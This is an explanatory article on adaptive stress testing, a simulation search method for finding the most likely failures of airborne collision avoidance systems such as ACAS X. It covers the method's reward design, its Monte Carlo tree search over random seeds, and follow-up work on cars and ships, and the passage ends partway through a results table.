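# Ritchie Lee's 2015 adaptive stress testing of airborne collision avoidance systems

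## Collision avoidance systems and the search for rare failures

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely way a safety-critical system can fail. A search program simulates the system many times, choosing the chance events in each run and using the results of earlier runs to steer later ones towards failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues presented the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference in Prague in September 2015. They applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing to prevent mid-air collisions.

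The paper has five authors. Ritchie Lee worked for the company SGT at Moffett Field in California, the site of NASA's Ames Research Center. Ole Mengshoel and Guillaume Brat also worked at Moffett Field, for Carnegie Mellon University. Mykel Kochenderfer was at Stanford University and Michael Owen was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The 2015 abstract outlines the search, its modest demands on the simulator, and trials with one and several intruding aircraft, and reports that the search did better than random simulation. The formulas, experimental settings and failure counts come from later papers. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) added a comparison with TCAS, the system that ACAS X is meant to replace. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) is a journal article that describes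 the whole method.

### What the systems do in the cockpit

Collision avoidance is the last of several layers that keep aircraft apart, after airspace design and the instructions of air traffic controllers. As Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in their review of the field, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the onboard equipment acts only in the final minute or so before a possible collision. Two collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, led the United States to require such equipment on large aircraft. The result was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which came into wide use in the mid-1990s.

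TCAS sends radio interrogations, at most once a second, to the transponders of nearby aircraft. Each reply carries the other aircraft's altitude, and the time it takes to arrive gives the distance. Direction is harder to determine, and the system estimates it from differences in the signal's strength and phase. It uses successive altitudes, which arrive in steps of 25 feet, to infer how fast the other aircraft is climbing or descending. ACAS X can also use other sources, including the satellite-based positions that many aircraft now broadcast through a system called ADS-B.

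When another aircraft comes near, TCAS and ACAS X first give a traffic alert, which prompts the crew to look for it. If the danger grows, they issue an instruction about vertical speed, called a resolution advisory, typically about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. ACAS Xa, the version built as a direct replacement for TCAS, chooses from the same advisories.

| Advisory | What the pilot must do |
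|---|---|
| Do not climb, or do not descend | Keep out of that direction altogether |
| Do not climb (or descend) faster than a stated rate | Stay within the limit |
| Maintain | Hold the present vertical speed |
| Climb (or descend) at 1,500 feet per minute | Accelerate at a quarter of *g* to that rate, then hold it |
| Climb (or descend) at 2,500 feet per minute | Accelerate at a third of *g* to that rate, then hold it |

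The last of these is a strengthened advisory, which the system may issue only after a weaker one in the same direction. In a reversal, the system directs the pilot one way and then the opposite way.

Simulations usually assume that a pilot takes five seconds to respond to a first advisory. An aircraft in level flight, accelerating upward at a quarter of *g*, then needs about three more seconds to reach a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, by which time it has gained barely 40 feet. Twenty seconds after the advisory, it has gained about 340 feet. If the other aircraft changes course in the meantime, it can cancel much of that gain.

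Two equipped aircraft must also avoid maneuvering in the same direction. In TCAS and ACAS X, the aircraft with the lower transponder address is the leader. It chooses its advisory first and tells the other aircraft, the follower, "do not climb" or "do not descend". The follower then chooses from the advisories this allows. Katz and colleagues note that choosing both advisories jointly would in principle be better, but it would require more communication and handle uncertainty poorly.

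### Hand-written rules and an optimised table

The two systems differ in how they select an advisory. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks whether the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below set thresholds. If they do, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then selects the mildest advisory in that direction that gives the required separation. In one example from the review, the requirement is 400 feet. Limiting or stopping the climb would not achieve this, but a descent at 1,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS selects that instead of a descent at 2,500 feet per minute.

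Many more rules cover uncertain tracks, strengthening and reversals. Changing any of them can affect both the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. The straight-line projections are also unreliable when pilots deviate from them. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. Even so, Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold when one aircraft carries it, and about 62-fold when both do and their pilots respond.

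ACAS X replaces the rules for choosing an advisory with a large table of numbers. For vertical advisories, each entry describes a situation by five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. The table contains a score for every possible advisory in that situation, and the system selects the advisory with the best score.

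ACAS X's designers compute the costs in advance by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of possible collision. They set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Starting one step before the end, the program averages the cost of each advisory over the ways the situation might develop, given random accelerations by the other aircraft and a random delay by the pilot. It records the best choice, moves back one step and repeats the calculation. In flight, the sensors cannot determine the exact situation, so ACAS X averages the precomputed costs over the situations that are plausible given the sensor readings.

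This produces some behaviour that people would be unlikely to write down as a rule. In a simplified example in the review, with both aircraft in level flight at nearly the same altitude, the best policy is to wait, because it is not yet clear which one will end up higher. The policy also gives no advisory in some situations very late in an encounter, even though a collision is imminent, because no manoeuvre would help by then and an alert carries a penalty.

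### ACAS X in 2026

RTCA, the US standards body for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018, according to the 2020 article by Lee and colleagues. They ran all their experiments on prototypes that predated the final standard.

Adoption has been slower. The FAA's technical standard order for ACAS Xa, which sets the requirements for manufacturers' equipment, took effect in February 2020. In March 2022, the agency stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II, the current generation of TCAS. But as of September 2023, nobody had applied for certification under the new order, according to the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023). US operating rules then allowed either system, while European rules still excluded ACAS Xa. The International Federation of Airworthiness, an industry body, says that Europe approved ACAS Xa in March 2025 and that the system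 is already replacing TCAS II on commercial aircraft.

In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Katz and colleagues judge that TCAS performed as designed in that accident, and they think it shows a need for ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters. According to a March 2026 summary by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026), a House bill would make the FAA require ACAS Xa on aircraft that must now carry TCAS. The House and Senate passed competing safety bills, and on 7 December 2026 leading lawmakers announced a compromise. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that a vote was likely that week and that the central provision was equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are.

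### How rare a failure is

Researchers who test these systems usually count near mid-air collisions instead of simulating actual ones. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This definition allows a simulator to treat each aircraft as a point. By one estimate, fewer than one in ten of these events would be a real collision.

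No collision avoidance system can prevent every collision, because sensors are noisy and pilots take time to respond. Earlier alerts could compensate for both, but many aircraft that seem to be converging will pass safely anyway, and crews who hear too many needless alerts stop trusting them. ACAS X was meant to better balance preventing collisions against avoiding needless alerts. The 2020 article reproduces FAA figures in which TCAS produced 252,656 alerts on a set of 293,101 simulated encounters and ACAS Xa produced 121,267 on the same set.

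The same 2018 figures show how seldom the systems fail. On 5,956,128 encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 2.179 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.744 in 10,000, or about one in 5,700, with ACAS Xa. The rate depends heavily on which encounters are tested. On a different set of 100,000, ACAS Xa failed about once in 53 encounters. These are rates per encounter, and most flights never come close enough to another aircraft to count as one.

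Direct Monte Carlo searches for such failures by drawing encounters at random, simulating each one and checking which fail. At a failure rate of one in 5,700, a tester needs about 17,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Measuring the rate with a standard error of ten per cent of its value takes around 100 failures, or 570,000 runs. Showing that ACAS Xa is safer than TCAS takes even more runs. If the tester draws a separate random sample for each system, the difference between the two rates reaches twice its standard error only at about 830,000 encounters per system.

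A fast simulator can reach those numbers, and direct Monte Carlo remains a sensible way to estimate the overall risk. It is much worse at explaining that risk, because it finds failures at random and doesn't search for likelier versions of the ones it has found. If a tester wants to know how one particular starting position could lead to a failure, such failures may also be far rarer than the average. Katz and colleagues give the example of a one-in-a-billion probability, which takes billions of runs to estimate reliably.

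### Other ways of looking for failures

Testers can improve the odds of finding a failure through importance sampling, which means drawing dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correcting the estimate for the bias. This requires a good distribution to draw from, which is difficult to find. Lee and colleagues objected in 2020 that the method also ignores the way an encounter unfolds step by step.

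Experts can instead write scenarios by hand or vary a few quantities systematically, as an earlier study of TCAS did for head-on encounters. These methods are easy to carry out and understand, but they cover only situations that somebody thought of or that a few parameters can describe. Flight tests cover even fewer situations. The development team flew 279 scripted encounters in the two main rounds of tests for ACAS Xa.

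Unlike sampling, formal methods can prove that a failure cannot happen. Probabilistic model checking represents an encounter as a set of discrete states with probabilities of moving between them, and examines every state. Hybrid systems theorem proving models the aircraft's motion as continuous. Researchers used it to prove when an idealised advisory avoids a collision, then compared those results with the advice of ACAS X's core components to find states in which that advice might fail. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2018 that these studies dealt with core components of ACAS X and generally used simpler models of aircraft and pilots, because the complete system was too large. A proof about the simplified model does not establish what the full software will do when a pilot responds late to a second advisory.

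Adaptive stress testing is most closely related to falsification methods, which use optimisation to search for a counterexample instead of a proof. Some of these methods minimise a measure of how far the system is from breaking a requirement. Others grow a tree of simulated paths through the system's possible states, which requires reading those states and measuring the distance between them. The FAA supplied ACAS X to Lee's group as compiled software that hid its internal state, so the group could not use the tree-growing methods on it.

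Falsification methods also generally look for the most severe violation. For aircraft that can be the wrong target, because some collision is nearly always possible in a simulator that lets pilots do anything, even if it takes absurd flying. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2014 that tests of the ACAS X prototype had concentrated on nuisance alerts and on showing a lower overall risk than TCAS. In 2015, Lee used adaptive stress testing to look for the most likely of the remaining failures.

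## Turning an aircraft encounter into a decision problem

Adaptive stress testing searches for a likely failure in a simulator that runs one encounter at a time. The simulator repeats a cycle for each aircraft once per simulated second. The sensors measure the situation, the collision avoidance software determines whether to issue an advisory, the pilot chooses commands, and a model of the aircraft's motion calculates its next position. The two aircraft also exchange coordination messages. An encounter ends at a near mid-air collision or after 50 cycles.

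### What the simulator fixes and what it leaves to chance

For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues took the starting positions, speeds and headings from the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model, a statistical model of how aircraft meet, built from radar recordings of the whole US airspace. They drew starting positions that were realistic but likely to lead to a near mid-air collision. Each search kept its starting position fixed and looked for the most likely failure from that position only.

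For encounters between three aircraft, the simulator placed them at equal angles around a circle, all heading for the centre, and drew their airspeeds, altitudes and vertical speeds uniformly at random from set ranges. Without intervention, their paths would cross after about 40 seconds.

The sensors are perfect, so the ACAS X prototype receives each intruder's relative position and its own aircraft's altitude, heading and vertical speed without noise.

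The pilot model combines how the pilot intends to fly without an advisory with how the pilot responds to one. For the intended flight, the encounter model supplies random commands for acceleration, vertical speed and turn rate each second. The response is fixed. Every pilot obeys a first advisory perfectly after the usual five seconds, and a later one, such as a reversal, after three. During the delay, the pilot keeps flying as intended or, if the advisory is a later one, keeps following the previous advisory. If the second advisory comes within two seconds of the first, the pilot skips the first.

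Only the pilots' manoeuvres are random. A pilot following an advisory cannot choose a vertical speed but can still turn or change airspeed at random. For five seconds after receiving a first advisory, a pilot can still manoeuvre freely and may descend despite an instruction to climb.

### The adversary's decisions

Lee's group treated this simulation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of decisions in which each one affects the situation that follows, and which has five elements.

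| Element | In the encounter |
|---|---|
| State | Everything that affects what happens next, including positions, speeds, pending advisories and the software's memory |
| Action | The disturbance for the next second, meaning the pilots' own commands |
| Transition | One cycle of the simulator, which produces the next state |
| Reward | A number that favours failures and likely manoeuvres |
| Discount factor | 1, so that late rewards count as much as early ones |

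"Markov" means that the encounter's next state depends only on its present state and the action taken. The 2020 article gives this version of the decision problem for a simulator whose state is fully visible. The search could not see ACAS X's memory, so in the experiments it chose random seeds instead of setting the manoeuvres directly.

The decision-maker is an adversary, not a pilot or the collision avoidance system. This adversary is a program that chooses the disturbances to make the system fail. ACAS X's designers had used a similar calculation to prevent collisions.

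To discourage absurd flying, the goal takes likelihood into account. Write s for the state, x for the disturbance and p(x|s) for the probability density of that disturbance in that state. The adversary must find the sequence of disturbances that maximises

p(x₀|s₀) × p(x₁|s₁) × … × p(xₙ|sₙ)

among all sequences that end in a near mid-air collision. This product is the path likelihood. A violent manoeuvre has a low density and pulls the whole product down, so the adversary should use one only if gentler flying cannot produce a failure.

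### From the goal to a reward

Reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error algorithms that the group used, maximises a sum of rewards and cannot work directly with a product or a side condition. The 2020 article therefore replaces the goal with a reward for each step:

- If the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision, the adversary receives R_E, a constant of zero or more.
- If it ends without one, the adversary receives −d, where d is the miss distance, the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest approach.
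- At every other step, it receives log p(x|s).

The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Suppose one failure path has densities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at its three steps, and another has 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Their products are 0.010 and 0.016, and the sums of their natural logarithms are −4.61 and −4.14. The second path ranks higher by both measures because a larger number has a larger logarithm. All failure paths receive the same R_E, so the total reward ranks them in order of likelihood.

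Lee and colleagues go further and say that maximising the reward achieves the goal. That requires every failure to score higher than every encounter without one, which the reward does not guarantee. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one path is very unlikely but ends in a failure, while another consists of ordinary flying and ends with the aircraft 120 feet apart vertically, which is not a failure.

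| | Failure | 120-foot miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of logarithms | −180 | −40 |
| Total reward if R_E = 0 | −180 | −160 |
| Total reward if R_E = 1,000 | 820 | −160 |

With R_E at zero, which the definition allows, the adversary prefers the miss. With R_E at 1,000, it prefers the failure.

The last line of the article's derivation obscures this problem by replacing the sum of logarithms with the product of densities and leaving the other terms unchanged. The two expressions are not equivalent. In the example, both products are practically zero, so the last line would score the failure at about 0 and the miss at about −120 even with R_E at zero, which reverses the ranking under the actual reward. The article justifies the replacement by the convexity of the logarithm, but the logarithm is concave. The ranking of failure paths is preserved because the logarithm is an increasing function, and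 that argument works only when the remaining terms are equal.

The text after the derivation supplies the missing condition that the gap between R_E and −d must be "sufficiently large". How large depends partly on the unit of distance. Two aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision are always at least 100 feet apart, so in feet the penalty for a miss is at least 100 points. Even with R_E at zero, a miss could outscore a failure only if its path likelihood were more than 10⁴³ times as high. In nautical miles, the penalty for a 120-foot miss would be only 0.02 points, and almost any uneventful flight could outscore an unlikely failure.

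A later version of the reward makes the condition explicit. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a failure a reward of zero and every other ending a large penalty, α, plus an optional penalty such as the miss distance. This has the same effect as setting R_E to α, because the two versions differ by the same amount on every path. In the paper's example of a car at a pedestrian crossing, α is 100,000.

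They also describe the aircraft experiments as using an infinite penalty and no miss distance, citing the 2015 paper. This conflicts with the 2018 and 2020 papers, which both use the distance at closest approach, so it is uncertain which reward the 2015 experiments used.

### When the closer aircraft is the safer one

The miss distance is meant to guide the search before it finds a failure. Without it, a pass at 200 feet and a pass at two miles would differ only in how likely the manoeuvres were. Lee and colleagues argued in 2018 and again in 2020 that the distance at closest approach is a good measure because it shrinks as the paths draw together and is smallest at a near mid-air collision.

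The failure region extends 500 feet horizontally but only 100 feet vertically, so whether an encounter is a failure depends on the direction of the separation as well as the distance. If two aircraft pass 450 feet apart at the same altitude, the encounter is a failure. If one passes 150 feet directly above the other, it is not, although the aircraft are only a third as far apart.

The measure can also misdirect the search. A pass 510 feet apart at equal altitude receives a 510-point penalty, although the aircraft need to be only slightly more than 10 feet closer for it to become a failure. The overhead pass receives a penalty of only 150 points, although the aircraft need to be more than 50 feet closer. The reward is therefore higher for the overhead pass, even though the adversary would do better to refine the first. This can make the search less efficient, but it doesn't change which encounters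 count as failures, because the simulator checks the two limits separately.

A better measure follows from the definition of the failure. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) write the safety requirement as a rule that the horizontal and vertical separations must never both be below their limits at the same moment. The usual way to score such a rule is to subtract each limit from the corresponding separation, take the larger result at each moment, and find the lowest of these values during the encounter. The level pass at 510 feet then scores 10, the overhead pass scores 50 and the 450-foot failure scores −50, which ranks them correctly.

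According to the survey, quantities with large values can dominate scores of this kind. Horizontal distances in an encounter are often thousands of feet, so they would outweigh most changes in altitude. Dividing each separation by its own limit would reduce the problem. The three passes would then score 1.02, 1.5 and 0.9, and any score below 1 would be a failure.

### Why the path likelihood is not a probability

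One of the failures in the 2020 article has a path likelihood of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The pilots' commands vary continuously, so any exact sequence of them has zero probability. The simulator therefore uses probability densities, as Lee and colleagues stated in 2018. To get a probability, a density must be multiplied by the width of a range of values, such as all turn rates within a tenth of a degree per second of the chosen one. The path likelihood also leaves out how often aircraft meet in that starting position. It therefore does not mean that the failure would happen once in 190 quadrillion encounters, and the 2020 article calls it an "unnormalized measure" of likelihood.

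Probability densities can be greater than 1, and they depend on the unit of measurement. If a turn rate is spread evenly over a range of 0.1 radians per second, its density is 10. In degrees per second, the same range is 5.7 wide and the density is 0.17. The logarithm is positive in the first case and negative in the second, so the unit would determine whether an extra step of the same flying increases or reduces the total reward.

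Changing the unit multiplies the likelihoods of two paths of equal length by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same, but it can change the ranking of paths of different lengths. The failure at 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ occurred after 36 seconds. Another, at 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, occurred after 48 seconds and appears about 12 times likelier. If each second contributed one density for the turn rate of one aircraft, in radians, converting it to degrees would divide the first likelihood by 57.3 thirty-six times and the second forty-eight times. The first failure would then appear about 10²⁰ times likelier than the second. This calculation is also only an illustration, and the two encounters had different starting positions, but the same problem can arise within one search when failures occur at different times.

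Even with a consistent ranking, finding the top-ranked path does not measure the overall risk. Koren and colleagues value the most likely failure partly because no other failure can be likelier, but this compares only individual paths. Many slightly less likely paths may together account for most of the danger, and the 2021 survey treats estimating the total probability of failure as a separate task.

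### Unavoidable and repeated failures

When researchers applied the method to automated cars, it often found uninformative failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported that the search tended to find collisions the car could not have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped vehicle, and that it kept finding the same type. Both problems arise because the method searches for the most likely failure. If that failure is a pedestrian walking into a car, the search should return it, along with many close variants.

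To exclude unavoidable failures, they counted a collision only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a set share of the time. They judged this by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules about safe distances and proper braking. They trained one adversary with the ordinary reward and another with the new one, and sampled 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each. The car was not at fault in the most common type of collision found with the ordinary reward. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every recorded collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the simulation. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it.

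To reduce repetition, they gave the adversary a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those of earlier failures. They tested this separately, with two cars and two pedestrians, and set a target of 25 failures for each search.

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car moves too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
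| One car moves too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two faults in the driving software that the ordinary search had missed, although most results were still uninformative. The bonus also changes the goal, since an unusual failure can now rank above a more likely one.

Lee's group made a similar but simpler change for aircraft in 2018. The ACAS X team already knew that a pilot who accelerates hard against an advisory can cause a near mid-air collision, and wanted to see other cases, so the group added a heavy penalty for such manoeuvres. The penalty relies on experts to recognise which failures are uninteresting, whereas the bonus for different paths needs only a measure of how different the paths are.

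Unrealistic behaviour by the adversary is still a problem in recent work. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) builds on the 2020 goal and reward to test collision avoidance for ships. In earlier maritime studies, the adversary directly controlled the other ship's acceleration at short intervals, which could produce jerky, overly aggressive courses. In the 2026 study, it chooses waypoints instead. It can select a new waypoint only when the ship reaches the previous one, and each must bring the ship nearer its destination. An earlier version with a single hostile ship found near-collisions but no collisions. The 2026 version uses several ships, penalises abrupt course changes, and generates scenarios that lead to collisions.

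### Searching without a miss distance

Another drawback of the miss distance, besides the shape of the failure region, is that somebody has to devise such a measure for each new application. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, note that this may be difficult or impossible. Without the measure, the adversary learns nothing about failures until it happens to cause one. Meanwhile, the reward for likely disturbances encourages normal behaviour, which in a well-designed system leads away from failure.

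They tried Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on video games in which points are rare. It stores the situations it has already reached. For each run it picks one, favouring those that look valuable or that it has seldom tried, repeats the actions that led there, and explores from that point. A second stage trains a neural network to improve on the best failure found, beginning at the last step and working backwards.

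Their test used a car and a pedestrian at a crossing. They compared Go-Explore with Monte Carlo tree search, the algorithm Lee's group had used for aircraft, and with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. With a miss distance and an easy starting position, all three found failures, and deep reinforcement learning found the most likely one. In a harder 50-step case without a miss distance, deep reinforcement learning found none. Tree search and Go-Explore both found failures, and tree search's were more likely. When the researchers halved the time step, doubling the number of steps to 100, only Go-Explore found a failure.

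The second stage improved every failure it was applied to, but its batches were ten times as large as those in the original searches, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. Tree search worked without a miss distance in a pedestrian crossing problem with the same 50-step limit as the aircraft encounters. This is weak evidence that it could also work without one for ACAS X, because a single pedestrian crossing is a much simpler problem.

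### Sampling many failures instead of finding one

More recent work questions whether testers should look for a single most likely path. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, object that adaptive stress testing tends to settle on one type of failure. They aim to produce a varied sample in which each type is about as common as it is among real failures.

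Their method uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of disturbances. It begins with ordinary disturbances, simulates them and measures how close each run came to failure. It then trains the model on the more dangerous runs, generates new disturbances and repeats the process with a stricter threshold until it produces actual failures. The group tested it on five problems, including an F-16's automatic system for avoiding the ground, where each run involved 1,200 disturbances. The method reproduced the range of failures better than adaptive stress testing and another established method.

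Checking such a sample requires comparing it with a large set of true failures. For a simulated lunar lander, the group ran two billion direct Monte Carlo simulations, which took 520 days of computing time. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies the same idea to a car's perception errors. It evaluates the model by the share of its simulations that end in a collision, how well they match the common types of failure, and how much of the full variety of failures they cover.

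Sampling also avoids the difficulty with units. Converting a turn rate from radians to degrees does not change the share of failures that involve a sharp turn, though it can change which path has the highest density.

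## Searching the encounters with Monte Carlo tree search

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need to read the simulation's state and set the next action directly. The ACAS X prototype is a closed program with a hidden memory. Two encounters with the aircraft in identical positions can continue differently because the software has stored different tracks or advisories. The program's interface only let testers start it and move it forward, so they could not save a copy at second 20 and return to it later. Lee and colleagues solved both problems by controlling the simulator's random numbers.

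### Seeds in place of manoeuvres

A computer produces "random" numbers with a formula that always gives the same sequence from the same seed. Only the pilots' commands are random in the aircraft simulator, so the seed for a given second determines what every pilot does in that second. The adversary picks a seed, and the simulator turns it into turn rates, accelerations and vertical speeds.

The search algorithm uses the list of seeds that led to a situation as its state. Suppose the seeds 7, 52 and 19 lead from the starting position to a certain situation after three seconds. The same seeds will always lead there, so the list [7, 52, 19] identifies the situation completely, including the hidden parts of ACAS X's memory. To return to it, the algorithm resets the simulator and replays the list. This works only if the seeds control every random process in the simulator.

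The simulator has to offer three functions.

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| Initialise | Resets the encounter to its fixed starting position |
| Step | Takes a seed, draws the disturbance and advances the encounter by one second; returns the disturbance's probability density, whether a near mid-air collision has occurred, and the miss distance |
| Check for the end | Reports whether the encounter has reached a failure or the time limit |

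The reward depends only on the three values from each step, but getting them requires some access to the simulator. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* that the environment may have to expose its probabilities even though the system under test remains a black box.

A large simulator often has many components, each with its own memory. Using seeds, developers don't have to combine these memories into one description of the simulator's state. The list of seeds is also a complete record of a failure, so developers can replay the failure.

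The drawback is that seeds have no meaningful order. Seeds 52 and 53 give unrelated manoeuvres, so the algorithm can't make a turn slightly gentler by changing the seed slightly. It can only try another seed. Each seed also sets every pilot's commands, so the algorithm can't keep one pilot's manoeuvre and change another's.

### One iteration of the search

Monte Carlo tree search is best known for its use in programs that play Go. In the aircraft search, the root of the tree is the starting position, each branch is a seed, and each node is the list of seeds that leads to it. The algorithm counts the visits to each node. For each seed tried there, it stores the number of tries and the average total reward that followed.

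Each iteration simulates one encounter from beginning to end:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the algorithm either draws a new seed or picks one it has already tried, and advances the simulator. It repeats this at each node until it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds that situation to the tree as a new node.
3. **Rollout.** It draws seeds uniformly at random until the encounter ends. This produces manoeuvres as often as the pilot model does, so a rollout is a direct Monte Carlo simulation from that point onwards.
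4. **Update.** It works back to the root and adjusts the average for each seed it used inside the tree.

If a seed's first four tries averaged −300 and the fifth returns −200, the new average is −300 + 100/5, or −280.

The tree does not store the seeds drawn in a rollout. Suppose an iteration adds a node six seconds into the encounter and its rollout ends in a near mid-air collision at second 38. The averages for the first six seeds improve, but the tree alone would lose the 32 seeds that completed the failure. The algorithm therefore separately records the highest total reward so far and the full list of seeds that produced it, and returns that list at the end. Lee and colleagues expected the best path to come from a rollout in most searches.

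The averages can also steer the search away from a failure it has already found. In an invented example, ten tries of one seed produce nine misses at −400 and one failure at −40, while ten tries of another produce only misses at −350. The averages are −364 and −350, so the second seed looks better although only the first has led to a failure. The separate record preserves the failure but doesn't send the algorithm back to that branch. More visits reduce the problem, because the algorithm gradually concentrates on the better continuations, which raises the average.

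### Choosing between old seeds and new ones

When the algorithm picks among seeds it has already tried at a node, it takes the one with the highest value of

Q + c·√(log N / n)

where Q is the seed's average total reward, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that seed there, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for seeds with few tries.

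Lee and colleagues set c to 100. At a node with 2,000 visits, a seed tried 4 times has a bonus of 138 points and one tried 25 times has a bonus of 55. The algorithm picks the seed tried less often unless the other's average is at least 83 points higher. If the simulator measures miss distance in feet, 83 points equals 83 feet of miss distance. It also equals a factor of about 10³⁶ in likelihood. A failure that is a million times likelier than another scores only 14 points higher. With these settings, the bonus can easily outweigh the differences in likelihood that the search is supposed to refine.

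A separate rule, called progressive widening, controls when the algorithm draws a new seed. It adds one only while the node has fewer than k·N^α seeds. Without this limit, the algorithm would draw a new seed on every visit, because the supply is practically unlimited and an untried seed has an infinite bonus. It would then never learn which of the old seeds were good.

With the published settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node gains its first three seeds on its first, third and sixth visits. It has about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000, so the algorithm tries each seed at the root about six times on average. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2015 search as using double progressive widening, which also limits the number of next states stored for each action. The 2020 version omits that second limit because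 a seed can lead to only one next state.

Widening also limits how deep the tree can grow, since every new seed uses up a visit. Even if all the remaining visits at every node went to a single branch, 2,000 iterations would extend the tree only about 25 seconds into the encounter. Two of the failures in the 2020 article happened after 36 and 48 seconds, so random rollouts must have supplied at least the last 11 seconds of the first and the last 23 of the second. Those final manoeuvres were the best of the random samples, and a longer search might have found more likely ones.

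### Cost and guarantees

Each iteration runs at most 50 simulator steps, so a search of 2,000 iterations takes at most 100,000 steps for one starting position. A set of 100 encounters takes at most 10 million steps. Replay adds no extra runs, but the simulator must repeat the early seconds of the encounter every time.

That repetition matters more when the simulator is slow. Lytskjold and Mengshoel (2023), in *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing*, worked on an autonomous ferry and noted that such simulators can take a second or more per run. At one second each, 2,000 runs take 33 minutes. Their version of the search periodically commits to the most visited seed at the root, discards the alternatives, and saves the simulator's state so that later runs can start there. It can also use neural networks trained on earlier trees to guide selection and rollouts. Saving the state makes the method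 less independent of the simulator's internals, and a discarded branch may have contained the most likely failure.

Tree search with progressive widening converges on the best path only as the number of iterations approaches infinity. After 2,000 iterations, the search may return a failure that is not the most likely one, or miss a failure that exists. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters in the 2020 article, the search returned a path without a near mid-air collision. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such a result does not show whether a failure was unreachable from that starting position or the algorithm missed it.

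### The comparison with direct Monte Carlo

To test whether tree search was worth its overhead, Lee's group gave it and direct Monte Carlo the same computing time on a quad-core laptop. They matched time rather than the number of runs because maintaining the tree also takes time. Both methods searched 100 two-aircraft encounters of the same kind and returned the best path each had found when time ran out.

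Tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time limit increased, while direct Monte Carlo found none at any limit tested. The best paths from tree search also had a clearly higher average reward. Lee and colleagues had already reported in the 2015 abstract that tree search was significantly better at finding failures and maximising their likelihood.

This is strong evidence for the group's task of finding a failure from a given starting position. It is weaker evidence about direct Monte Carlo as testers usually apply it, because a tester estimating overall risk draws a new starting position for every run and will sometimes draw one from which a failure is easy to reach. In this comparison, Monte Carlo drew new manoeuvres for each run but always started from one of the same 100 positions.

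### Deep reinforcement learning on a pedestrian crossing

Tree search beat random sampling, but that doesn't make it the best available algorithm. Lee and colleagues chose it because it scales to large problems and is easy to adapt to hidden state, and they noted that other algorithms would also work. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning.

Their simulated car approached a crossing at 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The reward was highest for a collision reached with small accelerations and errors, so a reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

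| Pedestrians at the start | Steps, tree search | Steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, tree search without sensor errors | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the lane's centre | 4.9 million | 800,000 | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the lane's centre | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

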